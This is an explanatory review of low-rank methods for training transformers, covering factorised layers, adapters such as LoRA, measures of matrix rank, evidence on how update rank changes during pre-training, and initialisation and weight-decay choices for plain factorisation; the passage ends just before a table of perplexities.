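# Training transformers in low rank: from the first step, or after a dense warm-up

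## What low-rank training is and how rank is measured

Low-rank training methods represent a large weight matrix in a neural network, or the change that training makes to it, as the product of two much thinner matrices. The thin matrices hold fewer numbers, so training them takes less memory and, in some versions, less arithmetic. Researchers apply these methods mostly to transformers, the network design behind most current language models, because matrices account for most of a transformer's size.

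The best-known use of low-rank training is fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found that low-rank changes were enough for this, and their method became the standard one. Low rank proved harder to use in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model starts from random weights and learns from general text. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cuttlefish*, noted that networks trained in low rank from scratch often lose accuracy, and that the usual remedy was to train ordinary matrices first and switch later. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, trained a 454-million-parameter language model in low rank from the first step. It matched an ordinary model of 780 million parameters trained with the same amount of computation.

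### Weight matrices, rank and singular values

A layer of a transformer takes in a list of n numbers and produces m numbers, each a weighted sum of all the inputs. The weights form a matrix W with m rows and n columns. In GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, each block has four such matrices in the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and two in the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Weights are called dense when they are stored as a full matrix and training adjusts every entry.

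The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If every row is a multiple of a single row, the rank is one. The rank cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller, and a matrix that reaches this limit has full rank.

Singular values describe a matrix in more detail than its rank does. Every matrix turns its input, stretches it by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and turns it again. The singular values are the amounts of stretch, listed by convention from largest to smallest. The largest is the spectral norm, and the number of singular values above zero is the rank. Setting all but the r largest to zero gives the closest matrix of rank r to the original, with an error that depends only on the values dropped. A matrix whose singular values fall off quickly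 can therefore be approximated well by a low-rank matrix, even if none of them is exactly zero.

### The factorised layer

The first way to train in low rank is to use a factorised layer, which replaces W with the product ABᵀ and stores only the two thin matrices A (m × r) and B (n × r). The input passes through Bᵀ, which reduces it to r numbers, and then through A, which expands those to m. The product can have any rank up to r.

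A factorised layer of rank r has r(m + n) weights, while a dense m × n layer has mn. For example, a transformer that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by 1,024 numbers often has feed-forward matrices of 1,024 by 4,096. A dense matrix of this size has 4.19 million weights. At rank 256, the two factors together have 256 × 5,120 = 1.31 million, or 31% as many. The saving shrinks as the rank rises and disappears at r = mn/(m + n), which is about 819 here. Above that rank, the factorised layer has more weights than the dense matrix, even though full rank is 1,024.

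Whole models shrink by less than this example might suggest. Janson and colleagues set the rank to a quarter of n, which only halves the number of parameters in a square matrix, and they left the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers) dense. Their factorised model kept 58% of the dense model's parameters.

Keeping a layer's weights low-rank limits what the layer can represent. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a linear regression y = Wx. If the best W is high-rank, no optimiser will find it among low-rank matrices. Whether a transformer's best weights are high-rank is an empirical question. Measuring the rank of trained matrices does not answer it, since a dense model may use its full rank without needing it.

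### The adapter

The second way freezes a dense matrix W₀ and trains only a low-rank product added to it: W = W₀ + ABᵀ. The added product is called an adapter, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the original form. In LoRA, W₀ comes from a finished model. One thin matrix starts at random values and the other at zero, so the product is zero and training starts from the finished model. After training, a developer can add the product into W₀ and store a single dense matrix, which runs at the same speed as the original.

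An adapter saves memory during training, when each weight in a dense layer needs three further numbers. The first is its gradient, which shows the direction in which a change to the weight would reduce the error. The backward pass computes the gradients, working from the network's output to its input. The other two numbers are running averages of the gradient and of its square, kept by Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second to set the size of the step. For a model of 7 billion parameters at two bytes per number, the GaLore paper gives 14 GB for the weights and 42 GB for the gradients and averages.

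A frozen matrix needs no gradient or optimizer moments. *GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the memory for a frozen matrix and its adapter as mn + 3r(m + n), excluding gradients. The adapter's gradients bring the total to mn + 4r(m + n). Hu and colleagues reported that using adapters reduced the memory for fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

Arithmetic falls by much less. The count in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article that the AI company published in 2025, covers three steps for each dense matrix: multiplying the input by W, carrying the error signal back through W, and computing the gradient of W. Each step costs mn multiplications per token. Freezing W removes only the third, because the signal still has to pass through the matrix in both directions, and the adapter adds 3r(m + n) of its own. Applied to the layer of 1,024 by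 4,096, the formulas give these figures, in millions:

| Form of the layer | Weights stored | Weights, gradients and Adam's averages | Multiplications per token in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.19 | 16.78 | 12.58 |
| Factorised, rank 256 | 1.31 | 5.24 | 3.93 |
| Adapter, rank 256 | 5.51 | 9.44 | 12.32 |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 4.28 | 4.52 | 8.63 |

At rank 256 the adapter cuts training memory by 44% and arithmetic by 2%. Even at rank 16 it needs more than two thirds of the dense layer's multiplications, and above rank 273 it needs more than the dense layer. The arithmetic figures are counts of operations, and measured time also depends on the hardware.

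Unlike a factorised layer, an adapter allows W to have full rank, but it limits the change W − W₀ to rank at most r. This limit matters little when W₀ comes from a good model and much more when W₀ is random. ReLoRA loosens it by periodically adding the adapter's product into the frozen matrix and starting a new adapter, because a sum of several low-rank matrices can have a higher rank than any one of them.

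GaLore compresses each gradient to low rank before Adam stores its averages, then expands the resulting update and applies it to the dense weights. It does not factorise the weights or add an adapter, so the finished model is as large as one from ordinary training.

### Three measures of rank

Ordinary rank is of little use for trained networks. Random starting weights have full rank, and Wang and colleagues point out that trained weight matrices do too, even when most of their singular values are close to zero. Researchers instead use softer measures, three of which recur in this literature.

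The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. Wang and colleagues use it to choose the rank of each factorised layer.

The effective rank of a matrix is the exponential of the entropy of its singular values, after scaling them to sum to one. It measures how evenly the singular values are spread. It is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In *Investigating ReLoRA*, Weiss, Africa and colleagues (2025) take the formula from Roy and Vetterli (2007) and divide the result by the layer's width to compare models of different sizes.

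The third measure is the number of singular values above a fixed threshold. *ReLoRA* (Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold at 0.1.

A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 shows how the three work:

- **Stable rank:** (16 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 16 = 1.375.
- **Effective rank:** the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their entropy is 1.75 × ln 2, and the exponential of that is about 3.36.
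- **Count above 0.1:** 4.

So the same matrix has a rank of about one, a little over three, or four, depending on the measure. The gap can be far wider in a matrix of realistic size. If one singular value is 10 and the other 1,023 are all 1, the stable rank is about 11 and the effective rank about 1,010, because stable rank is sensitive to a single dominant direction and effective rank to a long tail of small ones. A researcher who took the stable rank as the rank the layer needs would choose a factorised layer of rank 11, which could hold only about a tenth of the matrix's total squared singular values.

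The count's weakness is that it depends on scale. If every singular value in the first example is divided by 25, giving 0.16, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.04, stable rank and effective rank stay the same, but the count drops from 4 to 1. Updates to a network's weights shrink when the learning rate falls, as it normally does late in training, so the count can fall for that reason alone.

The measured rank also depends on which matrix a study uses. The weights include their random initial values, which can hide a low-rank change. In *InRank*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore measure the cumulative update, which is the current weights minus the initial weights. Other studies measure the window update, the change between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model). *InRank* also defines intrinsic rank as the smallest rank at which a network trained from scratch performs as well as the dense one.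 This rank depends on training outcomes, so it can't be calculated from a finished matrix.

### Perplexity

Most of these studies judge a language model by its perplexity on text held out of training. The model assigns a probability to each next token, the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A 1% increase in perplexity corresponds to an increase of about 0.01 in the loss.

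In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train models with about 350 million parameters on the same web text. The dense model reached a perplexity of 19.43 and GaLore reached 19.87. Lialin and colleagues had earlier reported 18.66 for a dense model of the same nominal size, trained on text from the same collection. The two dense models differ by 0.77, while GaLore differs from the dense model in its own study by only 0.44, which is a good reason to compare methods only within one study. Shivagunde and colleagues ran each method only once at each size, so even within their study a gap of a few tenths may be chance.

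Their results also show that a high measured rank does not guarantee quality. ReLoRA without a dense opening phase ended with higher stable and effective rank in its weights than SLTrain, a method that adds a sparse matrix (one with mostly zero entries) to a factorised one, but its perplexity was worse, at 29.99 against 20.64. Perplexity is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, since the method with the lowest perplexity at that size did not do best in every task category.

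### Two questions that sort the methods

The methods differ in many details, but they can be grouped by whether they start with a dense warm-up, which trains dense weights before the switch to low rank, and whether a dense matrix remains at the end of training.

| Method | Dense warm-up | Dense matrix at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plain factorisation | No | No |
| Spectron | No | No |
| InRank | No | Yes, in its basic form: the frozen random start |
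| Cuttlefish | Yes | No, in the layers that it factorises |
| PreLoRA | Yes | Yes |
| ReLoRA | Yes | Yes |
| Self-guided training | Dense weights run beside the factors and fade out | No |

Janson and colleagues developed the Spectron method. *PreLoRA* (2025) trains all the weights of an image transformer until their norms (overall sizes) and the loss have nearly stopped changing, then switches to adapters.

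Whether a run starts in low rank or with a dense warm-up largely determines how large a machine it needs. During a dense warm-up, the hardware must hold the dense weights with all their gradients and running averages, so switching to low rank later reduces average memory use but not the peak. The size of the finished model depends on whether training uses factorised weights or an adapter. A factorised model stays small and needs less arithmetic each time someone uses it, whereas an adapter is merged into a dense matrix of the original size.

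A dense warm-up is worthwhile only if early training needs something that low-rank updates cannot supply. Lialin and colleagues suggested one possibility, an initial high-rank phase. Drawing on earlier studies, they described training as either low-rank throughout or high-rank at first and low-rank afterwards. They also speculated that training is low-rank over short stretches.

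## Does the rank of a transformer's updates fall during training?

Measurements support parts of the idea that training needs high-rank updates at first and only low-rank ones later. Researchers have cited studies of several different quantities in its favour, however, and these quantities do not all change in the same direction:

| Quantity | What it is | What measurements show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The current matrix W | Stable rank falls early, then levels off |
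| Cumulative update | W minus its initial value | Stable rank rises |
| Window update | The change in W between two checkpoints | Rank is higher in dense training than under most low-rank methods; evidence of a trend over time is indirect |
| Gradient | The direction computed from one batch of examples | In small image classifiers, it soon lies mostly in a few directions, but training does not depend on those directions |
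| Dimension for fine-tuning | The fewest adjustable numbers that suffice to adapt a checkpoint to a new task | Falls steadily during pre-training, in the one model tested |

### The weights

Random starting weights have a fairly even spread of singular values. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of independent random entries has a stable rank of about 256, a quarter of its width. Training then enlarges some of the singular values. Suppose the largest starts at 1, so that the squares of all 1,024 values add up to about 256. If training doubles only that value, the sum rises to 259 and the stable rank drops to 259 / 4, or about 65. A rank-one change can therefore cut the stable rank of the weights by three quarters.

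Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *NuMuon*, tracked the stable rank of a language model's weights through pre-training. They trained a 28-layer model of the Qwen3-0.6B design on 16.8 billion tokens and compared two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights as matrices. It replaces a running average of the gradient, M = USVᵀ, with UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but sets every singular value to 1, so each update has full rank.

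Under AdamW, the stable rank of the weights dropped sharply at the start of training and then stabilised. Under Muon, it stayed high for the first few hundred steps, then gradually settled at a level somewhat higher than AdamW's but still far below the maximum. Dolatabadi and colleagues also found that the released weights of Moonlight and Kimi K2, two large models trained with Muon, had stable ranks that were a small fraction of the maximum. Muon's full-rank updates can therefore add up to weights with a low stable rank.

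*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a similar curve for attention weights during language pre-training, with stable rank dropping sharply early on and then leveling off. Models first trained on formal derivations or other symbolic data generally started with a lower stable rank than models that were not. Some of the early drop may therefore reflect structure that a network learns from almost any data, not just language.

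Other comparisons of Muon and Adam agree with the *NuMuon* result. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), attention weights trained with Muon had a higher stable rank and a higher entropy of singular values than those trained with Adam throughout pre-training. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), which covers a 124-million-parameter model over 5,000 steps, Muon's weights had higher entropy at every checkpoint, by 0.38 on average. If that entropy uses the same scaling as effective rank, Muon's effective rank was about 1.5 times as high. The rank of a trained matrix therefore depends partly on the optimiser, not only on the task.

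A low stable rank also does not mean that a model's smaller singular values can be discarded. Dolatabadi and colleagues compressed their Muon models by replacing each matrix with a low-rank approximation. Quality held at moderate compression but fell quickly beyond that.

Effective rank gives a very different impression of similar models. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that the released Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B base weights have effective ranks of 84% and 86% of full rank. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changed these figures by only 0.13% and 0.06%. Other researchers had taken such small changes as a sign that post-training is superficial.

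A control experiment in the same paper undermines that reading. Random noise of the same size as the real post-training update changed the smaller model's effective rank by only 0.5%, yet its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. So a flat effective-rank curve is not evidence that the weights have stopped changing in ways that affect accuracy. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that, across 108 small models of the OLMo design, the final effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's output into a score for each token, only partly predicted performance.

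### How weight decay lowers the rank of the weights

Weight decay can lower the rank of the weights by gradually shrinking the random initial weights. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts a multiple of the gradient at each step. With learning rate μ and decay strength λ, every step first multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ. After n steps, the weights are the old matrix scaled by (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ plus a weighted sum of the n most recent gradients.

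The rank of that sum has a limit. If the network applies the matrix m times to each example, one example contributes a gradient of rank at most m. A batch of B examples contributes at most mB, and n batches at most mBn. Galanti and colleagues chose n large enough to make the old copy negligible. They concluded that late in training, once the size of the weights has settled, the weights scaled to norm one lie within ε of some matrix of rank at most

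mB · ln(2/ε) / (2μλ).

This limit does not grow with the size of the network, but it can be very loose. One of their test networks had layers 10,000 wide, with B = 6, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.008 and m = 1. For ε = 0.3, the formula gives a rank of about 7,100.

For language models, the limit is too high to restrict the rank of the updates. A transformer applies each matrix at every token position, so mB is the number of tokens in a batch. Lialin and colleagues used about 590,000 tokens per batch for their 350-million-parameter model, whose width is 1,024, so even a single gradient could have full rank under this limit.

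The experiments still show an effect, though in image models. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and measured rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. Stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches all lowered the count, but batch size made little difference without weight decay. A small vision transformer followed the same pattern, and the effect on test accuracy was slight. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise found that stronger decay gave lower-rank weights, until very strong decay collapsed the weights altogether.

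### The cumulative update

The cumulative update begins at zero, and its rank grows. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers on three image datasets and GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They studied two matrix products in each attention head, one that determines which positions the head attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. They subtracted each product's initial value and measured the stable rank of the difference. With Adam and ordinary starting weights, the stable rank of the difference rose gradually during training but ended low compared with that of the starting weights.

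They also proved that rank grows in steps in a simplified transformer whose attention matrices are diagonal and where only the attention weights train, all starting close to zero. The steps occur because each entry near zero grows exponentially at its own rate, so small differences in rate soon become large differences in size. For example, if two entries start at 0.000001 and one grows twice as fast, the slower one has reached only 0.001 when the faster one reaches 1. The faster entry then reduces the loss quickly, while the others remain negligible. The loss levels off until the next entry has grown large enough to reduce it further, and each of these stages adds at most one to the rank.

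Practical training breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that it does not cover Adam or losses with exponential-like tails, such as the cross-entropy loss of language models. In their experiments with a six-layer vision transformer, smaller starting weights led to a lower final stable rank and a more clearly stepwise increase. Zhao and colleagues independently observed gradual rank increase in other layers and based InRank on it.

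Weight decay can raise the measured rank of the cumulative update even if the learned part stays low-rank. If decay has shrunk the random starting matrix W₀ to a fraction c of its original size, and training has added U, then the weights are cW₀ + U and the cumulative update is U − (1 − c)W₀. The second term has full rank because it is a scaled copy of a random matrix. An adapter on a frozen random matrix cannot reproduce this shrinkage, since the frozen matrix stays the same size.

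### The gradient

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradients of image classifiers soon concentrate in a few directions. It compared the gradient with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a network that sorts images into k classes, the loss curves strongly in about k directions and hardly at all in the rest. The share of the gradient's squared length in those k directions started small and soon came close to 1.

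Gur-Ari and colleagues checked the pattern across more settings with a test that takes less compute. If the gradient g lies in the strongly curved directions, multiplying it by the Hessian H should barely change its direction, so they measured the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. Averaged over the last 1,000 steps, the cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, including 0.89 for a convolutional network with Adam. They estimated 0.87 for a random vector within the strongly curved directions. The subspace spanned by these directions also changed little after about the first 100 steps.

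This concentration is a different property from low matrix rank. The gradient here is one long vector with an entry for every weight in the network. A single direction can change all the layers at once, and the part that belongs to one layer can be a matrix of any rank. Gur-Ari and colleagues also worked with only ten classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its subspace would not be tiny if the rule of one direction per class carried over.

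*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024) later found that the concentrated part of the gradient contributes little to learning. When Song, Ahn and Yun kept only the part of each SGD update in the directions where the loss curves steeply, the training loss stopped falling. When they removed that part instead, training worked about as well as usual. Successive steps in those directions tend to overshoot and cancel out, so a large gradient there need not mean much progress.

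A small subspace can be enough for training if it contains the right directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by whether training amplifies, preserves or shrinks a small change to the starting weights. Restricting training to about 750 amplified directions, or about 1,000 shrunken ones, did not significantly harm the final test loss of a small network. SGD made no progress when restricted to the preserved directions. These directions come from analysing a full training run, so they do not reduce the compute needed to train from scratch.

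### The dimension needed for training and fine-tuning

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many adjustable numbers a network needs in order to learn a task. They wrote its D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the random start, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Only z trains. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

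A network with 199,210 weights needed only about 750 adjustable numbers to classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network with 44,426 weights needed about 290. When Li and colleagues varied the width and depth of the first network, the number of weights changed by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension changed by a factor of only 1.33.

The measured dimension depends heavily on the 90% threshold. When Li and colleagues required performance indistinguishable from that of ordinary training, the dimension varied widely and could be almost as high as D. Pre-training studies compare perplexities that differ by a few percent, so a result for 90% of ordinary training's accuracy on handwritten digits is weak evidence about pre-training.

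Intrinsic dimension is also not a measure of rank, though its name resembles InRank's intrinsic rank. A change to the weights can be low-dimensional and full-rank at the same time. The first layer of the larger MNIST network, for example, is a 784 × 200 matrix. Changing a single number in z adds a multiple of one column of P to the weights, and the part of that column belonging to this layer is a random matrix of full rank, 200. Letting training freely choose even a rank-one change to this layer takes two factors with 784 + 200 = 984 numbers, more than the 750 needed for the whole network.

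Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pre-trained language models, with the pre-trained weights as θ₀. They used a fast structured random projection, because a dense P with 1,000 columns would take 1.32 TB for a model of 330 million weights. They also gave each layer its own trainable scale. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 adjustable numbers to reach 90% of ordinary fine-tuning's performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896.

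To see how this number changes during pre-training, they trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and tested a checkpoint every 10,000 steps on six tasks. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest dimension, between 100 and 4 million, that reached 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning from the same checkpoint. The required dimension fell steadily during pre-training, though harder tasks needed more dimensions than easy ones throughout. Weiss and colleagues object that the measurements cover only a 125-million-parameter model and only fine-tuning. The paper they criticize also compares larger models, but it tracks only this one during pre-training.

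This is the clearest evidence of something falling during training, and it helps explain why LoRA works well on finished models. Lialin and colleagues cited it as showing that the rank of the update needed for a later task falls with longer pre-training. But Aghajanyan and colleagues measured a dimension rather than a rank, and each of their random directions could change a layer by a full-rank matrix. They also measured the dimension needed to learn a new task after pre-training, and further pre-training might need a much larger change than a sentence-comparison task does.

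### Window updates and locally low-rank training

Lialin and colleagues proposed that training is "locally low-rank", meaning that a low-rank update can approximate a short stretch of training well, even though the change over a long stretch has high rank. Their plotted spectra covered 15,000 steps, over which dense training made a high-rank change.

The two halves of the proposal are compatible because ranks can add up. Take a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and eight successive updates, each of rank 128. If the first update changes only the first 128 rows, the second changes the next 128, and so on, the total can have rank 8 × 128 = 1,024, which is full rank. If all eight updates use the same 128 directions, the total still has rank 128. The measured rank of the total also depends on the sizes of the updates. The table assumes that each update has 128 equal singular values, and that different updates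 use perpendicular directions unless stated otherwise:

| Eight updates of rank 128 | Rank of the total | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Each half the size of the one before | 1,024 | 171 | 499 |
| Same directions every time | 128 | 128 | 128 |

The middle row resembles training with a falling learning rate. Updates keep adding new directions at the same rate, but the later ones are too small to affect the stable rank much. The stable rank of the total update can therefore level off even while new updates remain as varied as before.

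Shivagunde and colleagues measured window updates by subtracting consecutive checkpoints of models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. At 350 million, dense training had a higher-rank update than most of the low-rank methods, and GaLore and Fira came closest to it in effective and stable rank. Fira is a variant of GaLore that restores the part of the gradient GaLore discards. At the two smaller sizes, SLTrain was the next closest, followed by CoLA and then ReLoRA without a dense warm-up. CoLA factorises each layer and puts a nonlinear function between the two factors. CoLA, SLTrain and ReLoRA had too few small singular values in some of their attention updates.

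Shivagunde and colleagues mainly compare methods, but their results also give indirect evidence about change over time. For each model size, they took five checkpoints from each of six methods and correlated the stable rank of the window update with the average score on eleven language tasks. The correlations were 0.28, 0.62 and 0.35 at the three sizes. Later checkpoints generally score higher, so a steep fall in update rank during training would tend to make these correlations negative. The evidence is weak because the methods differ in both rank and quality, and because the paper reported the measures whose correlations had the same sign at all three sizes.

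The rank of a single update depends on the optimiser. *Musec* (2026) tracks the effective rank of individual updates in a medium-sized GPT model and finds Muon's updates close to full rank in every type of layer, so Muon training is not locally low-rank in the literal sense, even over a single step. At their best learning rates, Muon and its variants all reached a lower validation loss than Adam and AdamW. The optimiser also affects the rank of the gradients. In *Muown* (2026), a version of Muon that controls the size of each row of the weights gave gradients of higher effective rank throughout training.

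### Which forms of the claim hold

A weaker form of the local claim is that training can succeed with low-rank steps, whatever the rank of ordinary steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this with their optimiser NuMuon, which keeps only the k strongest directions of Muon's update and gives each the same size. In models of 0.6 to 1.8 billion parameters, it converged about as well as Muon. However, NuMuon picks new directions at each step from a full-size running average, which a method that stores only thin matrices cannot do.

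Results from GaLore and Fira suggest that the directions GaLore discards still have some value. In the 350-million-parameter runs of Shivagunde and colleagues, Fira reached a perplexity of 17.40, at least two points lower than either GaLore or the dense model. Fira also changes the scale of the updates, so the extra rank may not explain the whole gain. CoLA's result suggests the opposite, since it roughly matched the dense model, at 19.58, with a much lower-rank update.

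Training can therefore work when each step's update is low-rank, at least if the directions can change between steps. In ordinary training, Muon's updates are not low-rank, and there is no direct evidence that Adam's are. The stable rank of the weights does fall, mostly in the first part of training, and so does the dimension that a later task needs. But the rank of the cumulative update rises, and there is little evidence that pre-training updates need less rank as training proceeds.

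The early drop in stable rank shows that the start of training differs from the rest, and Cuttlefish switches to low rank when stable rank settles. But the drop doesn't show that the start needs dense weights, because a rank-one change could cause most of it, as in the example of the doubled singular value. Finding out whether a dense warm-up is necessary requires comparing the quality of finished models trained with and without one.

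## Factorising every layer at initialisation

Plain factorisation is the most direct test of whether training needs a dense warm-up. It stores each large matrix W as ABᵀ from the first step and trains both factors with Adam.

The product of two factors does not move the way a dense matrix does. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. By the chain rule, the gradient for A is GB and the gradient for B is GᵀA. A plain gradient step of size η on both factors therefore changes the product by

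−η(AAᵀG + GBBᵀ) + η²GWᵀG,

whereas a dense layer would change by −ηG. The size of the step depends on the current size of the factors, and if both are zero, neither ever moves. Adam rescales the gradients, but the change in the product still depends on the factors. Starting values and weight decay therefore matter more here than in a dense layer.

### Starting values

Designers of dense networks choose the random starting entries so that signals keep about the same size from layer to layer. A common rule sets the variance of each entry to one over the number of inputs. In a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, this gives singular values between 0 and about 2, whose squares add up to about 1,024. That sum determines the size of the output for a typical input, and the largest singular value determines how big the output can get. Two random factors of rank 256 do not reproduce both figures:

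| Starting values | Sum of squared singular values | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| Random factors, both with variance 1/1,024 | 256 | 1.8 |
| Random factors, each with variance one over its own number of inputs | 1,024 | 3.5 |
| Spectral initialisation | about 640 | 2.0 |

If both factors are initialised with a variance of 1/1,024, the typical output is half the size it should be. Applying the initialisation rule to each factor separately corrects the typical output but stretches some inputs far too much.

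Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, studied spectral initialisation as a remedy. It draws an ordinary random matrix W, computes its singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes W as UΣVᵀ with the singular values in Σ, and keeps only the r largest values with their directions. The factors start as

A = Uᵣ√Σᵣ and B = Vᵣ√Σᵣ,

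so their product is the closest matrix of rank r to the one that a dense network would have started from. The largest singular value stays the same. If the dense starting values did not make signals grow from layer to layer, the factorised ones will not either.

### Weight decay

On a dense layer, weight decay corresponds to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries and also the sum of the squared singular values. The obvious version for a factorised layer penalises A and B separately, but that is a different penalty, because

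(λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ λ‖ABᵀ‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the plain sum of the singular values. The two sides are equal when A and B share the singular values evenly. Khodak and colleagues found them almost equal throughout the training of a small image network, so decay on the factors was in effect a penalty on the nuclear norm.

A nuclear-norm penalty pushes small singular values to zero. Suppose the best matrix for a layer has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the loss is half the squared distance from it. With λ = 1, ordinary weight decay leaves 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, while the nuclear norm leaves 3, 1, 0 and 0. Factorisation already limits the layer's rank, and decay on the factors reduces it further by acting as a nuclear-norm penalty.

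Frobenius decay instead penalises the product, with the term (λ/2)‖ABᵀ‖². Each step subtracts a small multiple of ABᵀB from A and of BAᵀA from B, which can be computed using only thin matrices and r × r products.

Spectral initialisation and Frobenius decay both helped in image networks. A WideResNet reduced from 36.5 million parameters to 2.4 million had a CIFAR-10 test error of 5.31% with ordinary starting values and ordinary decay, and 3.86% with both changes. The uncompressed network had an error of 3.21%. The evidence for transformers is more mixed. When Khodak and colleagues factorised the linear and embedding layers of a translation model, spectral initialisation gave a large gain, but the benefit that Frobenius decay had shown in the full-size model disappeared. They also halved the width of the attention matrices in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. There, a version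 of Frobenius decay raised the score on a question-answering test from 87.35 to 87.69. The uncompressed model scored 88.55.

### Tests on GPT-2

Kamalakara, Locatelli and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Low Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks*, accepted that both techniques work but disputed the explanations. They trained a GPT-2-style model on LM1B, a text dataset of about a billion words, and factorised both feed-forward matrices and the matrix that produces the attention inputs. They set the rank to 62.5% of the maximum. With GPT-2's usual feed-forward width, the factorised layers then have roughly 80% as many weights as dense ones, so this was a mild test of compression.

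| Starting values | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense model | 37.67 |
| Ordinary random factors | 39.60 |
| Spectral initialisation | 38.78 |
| Spectral initialisation with every singular value set to 1 | 38.47 |

The last row is Kamalakara and colleagues' main evidence for their conclusion that only the singular directions matter. Replacing the singular values with ones gave a slightly better result, even though it discards the scale of the dense starting matrix, which Khodak and colleagues had argued was part of why spectral initialisation works. But the singular directions of a random matrix are also random, so setting the singular values to 1 amounts to starting from random factors whose columns are perpendicular and of equal length. The benefit may simply come from factors that do not favour some directions over others.

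Kamalakara and colleagues also questioned Khodak and colleagues' suggestion that Frobenius decay works by keeping the weights small, which makes each step larger relative to them. If that were so, halving the learning rate should hurt, but perplexity was lower at half the learning rate (38.78) than at the full rate (39.20). They proposed instead that ordinary decay lowers the rank of the product, which they measured as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. In a WideResNet, this measure was 16 with ordinary decay and 40 with Frobenius decay. In the transformer it was 206 and 207, and perplexity differed by only 0.09 between the two kinds of decay at the better learning rate. Both studies therefore suggest that Frobenius decay matters little in a factorised transformer, at least at these moderate ranks.

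Kamalakara and colleagues then tried a dense warm-up, training dense weights for 40,000 steps, a sixth of the run. They split each matrix into factors by the same truncated SVD, halved the learning rate and continued for 200,000 steps. This clearly improved the language models as their width grew from 1,024 to 2,560 numbers per token, though the published evidence is two plots without exact values. The warm-up made little difference to image networks. A WideResNet at 30% rank reached 81.53% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without it, and between 81.44% and 82.00% with it. The warm-up also left the final weights closer to those of the dense model, which suggests that the early steps determine the region of solutions where the factors end up.

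### How much quality plain factorisation costs

Two later studies trained larger models from scratch in almost the same way and reached opposite conclusions. Both used models of the LLaMA design, which Meta introduced for its language models, with about 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Both trained on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 256 tokens and batches of 512 sequences. The rank was a quarter of the width, or a third at 130 million. In the GaLore paper, Zhao and colleagues reported that plain factorisation failed badly. Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM*, found a moderate loss. These are the perplexities:

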